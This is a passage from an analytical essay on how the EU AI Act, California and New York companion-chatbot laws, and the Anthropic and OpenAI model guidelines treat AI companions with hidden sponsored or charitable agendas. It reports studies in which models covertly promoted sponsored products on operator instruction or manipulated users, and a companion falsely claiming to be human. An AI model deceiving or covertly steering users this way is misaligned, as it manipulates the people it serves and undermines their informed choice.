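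Most companions with a hidden agenda would fall outside the ban because they would not meet its fourth condition, significant harm. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or accumulates. The ban could cover one companion app described in the guidelines, which makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicide as a possible result. It does not apply to another, which uses a human-like manner and a sensitivity to emotion to keep people engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

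Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but not impaired informed decision-making. Loneliness is not on the list. The Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, and leaves the exploitation of lonely people to Article 5(1)(a), which also requires that their ability to make an informed decision be impaired. This is awkward because loneliness is probably the weakness AI companions are best placed to exploit.

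Authorities can fine a company that breaks either ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans became enforceable in August 2025. About a year after they had first applied, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the conditions differently.

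### Europe's duty to identify the machine

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A law amending the Act entered into force on 27 July and extended several other deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, but it did not extend this one. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the law deferred only one transparency duty, the marking of AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market.

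The charity has this duty even though another company built its companion, because the Act treats an organisation as the provider if it has a system developed and offers it under its own name, even for free.

The notice has to say that the other party is artificial, and a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough. One prominent notice before the first conversation will usually do, but the European Commission thinks companions are likely to need periodic reminders because their users may become attached or dependent. Companions must also identify themselves as artificial whenever someone asks. On this reading, the Nastia character that called itself "fully flesh and blood" would put its provider in breach if it gave that answer to a user in the EU. An exception covers cases where the machine's nature is obvious, such as characters in a single-player video game, but the Commission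 reads it narrowly.

One passage in the guidelines says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting" as well as their artificial nature. If regulators applied this to a sponsored companion, Sam would learn the name of the drinks company but not what it wanted from him. But the guidelines list companions and agents as separate examples, and a companion that tells a story about a hotel isn't obviously carrying out a task for anyone. The Article itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI.

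A provider that meets this duty can still break other laws. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices, even when they don't cause significant harm. A company can break it with accurate information if the presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A company that hides its sponsorship of a companion probably faces more legal risk under consumer law than under the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

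### California, New York and ten other states

California's SB 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, requires operators of AI companions to give clear notice that a companion isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not mention persuasion, sponsors or the operator's aims.

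New York enacted a law earlier in 2025 that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes as similar on transparency and safety. WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) reported that the state requires AI companions to carry disclaimers that they are not human.

By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, all twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also give minors extra protection, typically against sexual content, emotional manipulation and designs that maximise engagement. Several bar chatbots from posing as licensed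 mental health professionals. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

The states differ mostly in how far they go. Washington requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human, while several other states protect only minors from such claims. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. None of the common principles that Tobey and colleagues identify concerns what the operator wants users to believe or do.

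Two newer laws go much further for children. New York's S9051B takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). The law's text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve features that operators may not provide to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship, flatter the user, or present outputs as its own opinions or emotional appeals. It may not use what the user said about health or personal matters in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The list also covers secrecy, self-harm, sexual material, and the promotion of unlawful drinking or alcohol abuse.

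This law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, except those limited to purposes such as customer service. Operators must withhold the listed features from every user until they have checked the user's age, and they can't rely on a user's own claim to be an adult. If Sam lived in New York, he would get the children's version of his companion until he passed that check. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

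California's SB 1119, which the governor approved in September 2026, replaces SB 243's rules for minors. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to have emotions, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. They must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. Most of these requirements apply from July 2027.

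SB 1119 also comes closest among these state laws to requiring operators to disclose an agenda. They must clearly label any advertising they display to a child, and may not target the child with advertisements based on personal information from the chat.

| Rule | Identity | Agenda | Techniques | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Only as part of a deceptive technique | No duty to disclose it | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Must be significant |
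| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | Guidelines ask agents to say for whom they act | No | No |
| California SB 243 | Yes, if people would be misled | No | No | Suicide and self-harm, and sexual content for minors |
| New York's 2025 law | Yes | No | No | Suicide and self-harm |
| California SB 1119 (children) | Yes | Advertisements need a label | Flattery, claimed emotions, encouraged reliance and others | Physical, financial and severe emotional harm, among others |
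| New York S9051B (minors) | Yes | No | Flattery, emotional appeals, personal memory and others | Self-harm, alcohol, drugs, sexual content |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Many operators build their companions on another company's model, so the developer's rules can apply even where no law does. These rules are a form of self-regulation, like the values grid for educational dramas, but nobody outside the company has to sign them.

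Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, its Claude models should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. They should not flatter users or try to maximise their engagement or reliance. The constitution adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

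An operator can still give Claude another name and personality, limit what it talks about, and have it keep its instructions confidential. The operator can't have Claude deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, or make Claude work against the user's interests. So the Dot persona is acceptable, but her sulking and the drinks company's secret promotion are not.

The charity's undisclosed aim is harder to judge. A companion might be comfortable telling Sam that a health charity wants him to drink less, but never do so because he never asks. The test is whether Claude would be willing to disclose its influence, which is a weaker requirement than a duty to disclose it. But if the charity had ordered the companion to hide the aim, that order would suggest that the influence depended on Sam not knowing.

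OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its February 2025 version, which the company has since revised several times, says that the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. It says that steering can include selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts. This would describe the bookselling chatbots well, except for the words "of its own". An operator could argue that the agenda belongs to the charity or the drinks company, and that the model is only following instructions. The Model Spec partly supports that argument, because it ranks an operator's instructions above a user's, within limits that OpenAI sets.

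There is little evidence that such rules would stop a determined operator. In the tests in *Just Ask for a Table*, an operator's instructions were enough to make most models favour a sponsored flight. Such instructions also made Salvi and colleagues' chatbots hide their promotion of books. Google DeepMind's model sometimes used manipulative tactics even when told not to deceive anyone. None of these studies set out to test either company's document or followed a model through months of companionship. But they suggest that an operator can usually get a model to pursue a hidden agenda.

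The drinks company could also avoid these developers by modifying an openly available model, as Kirk and colleagues did, in which case no constitution would apply to the companion.

### Sam's charity and Sam's brewer under the rules

Version B, the charity's open serial, is lawful almost everywhere. In the EU, the charity must tell Sam he is talking to a machine, and it has gone further by telling him its aim. The European Commission treats openness about a system's objectives as a sign of lawful persuasion. The Commission also accepts a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques, provided users know about them and freely consent.

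Version C differs only in its secrecy, which the law mostly ignores. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as quitting smoking. The ban doesn't apply, because the stress of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The guidelines add that the chatbot makes no hidden attempts at influence "beyond promoting healthy habits", which implies that hidden attempts to promote healthy habits are acceptable. By the same reasoning, a charity can presumably use a story to secretly discourage people from drinking beer.

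This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, which say that people who are unaware of a technique or its impact have not chosen freely. By that standard version C is manipulative, but it is lawful because it probably does Sam some good. Under the law, then, the charity decides what is good for him, a question that has troubled makers of educational drama since the 1980s.

Good intentions would not always protect the charity. The guidelines also describe a well-being chatbot that leads some users to exercise so hard that they risk a heart attack. The ban applies if the provider has not taken suitable precautions, even if nobody intended the harm. Stopping suddenly can be dangerous for people who are physically dependent on alcohol, so a serial that secretly pushed heavy drinkers to quit overnight could fall under the ban. Sam drinks only a few beers, so he is unlikely to be harmed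 this way.

Version D has a worse aim but could fall outside the ban for the same reason, since Sam loses very little if he only switches brands. Under the Act's recitals, ordinary advertising is also not harmful manipulation in itself. The case would change if the serial led him to drink much more, and consumer law might cover the hidden sponsorship either way. In the United States, neither SB 243 nor New York's 2025 law requires the company to reveal itself to an adult who knows he is talking to a machine. American broadcasters, by contrast, must identify a storyline's sponsor.

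A fifteen-year-old would have much better protection from the drinks company. New York would forbid a companion to promote unlawful drinking to her, and California would require measures to prevent it from encouraging her to drink.

### Would stricter rules ban useful companions?

Lawmakers could close the gap around version C by banning more techniques, regardless of the harm they do. The usual objection is that this would also ban companions that help people, and S9051B shows how that could happen. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use what she told it to warn her. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might be encouraging her, or it might be breaking the rule on flattery.

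New York's list would also rule out SnehAI for minors as it stands, because the chatbot speaks as a fictional human doctor and presents itself as a trusted friend. Yet it may be useful to teenagers who can't ask their parents about contraception. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools and homework help as well. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but the law defines "companion" broadly enough to make the worry reasonable.

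Supporters can reply that the law bans certain features, not chatbots themselves. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the targeted features as those that simulate companionship through personification, emotional engagement and the use of personal data. SnehAI could drop the Dr Sneha persona and keep its expert-approved answers. Stories were only a small part of its use, so much of its value might survive, though some users may have written to it only because they knew her from television. The reply doesn't address the needs of the child with the allergy, who needs the chatbot to remember the allergy.

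A duty to disclose agendas would avoid most of this trouble because it would not restrict the techniques. The chatbot could keep the Dr Sneha persona and remember the peanuts, as long as it told users what its aims were and who had chosen them. It would lose some influence, though probably not most of it.

The main difficulty would be defining an agenda, since every tutor wants its pupil to learn and every company wants its product used. A workable law might cover only aims that are chosen by someone other than the user and concern what the user believes or does outside the conversation. It would also need to require audits, because an operator might not know what its companion had learned to do for a reward. California has already written part of such a law, requiring audits and labels on advertisements, but it covers only children. A court may have to decide whether a lager in the serial's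 hotel bar counts as an advertisement. If it does, the label requirement will apply for a fifteen-year-old listening in California but not for Sam.
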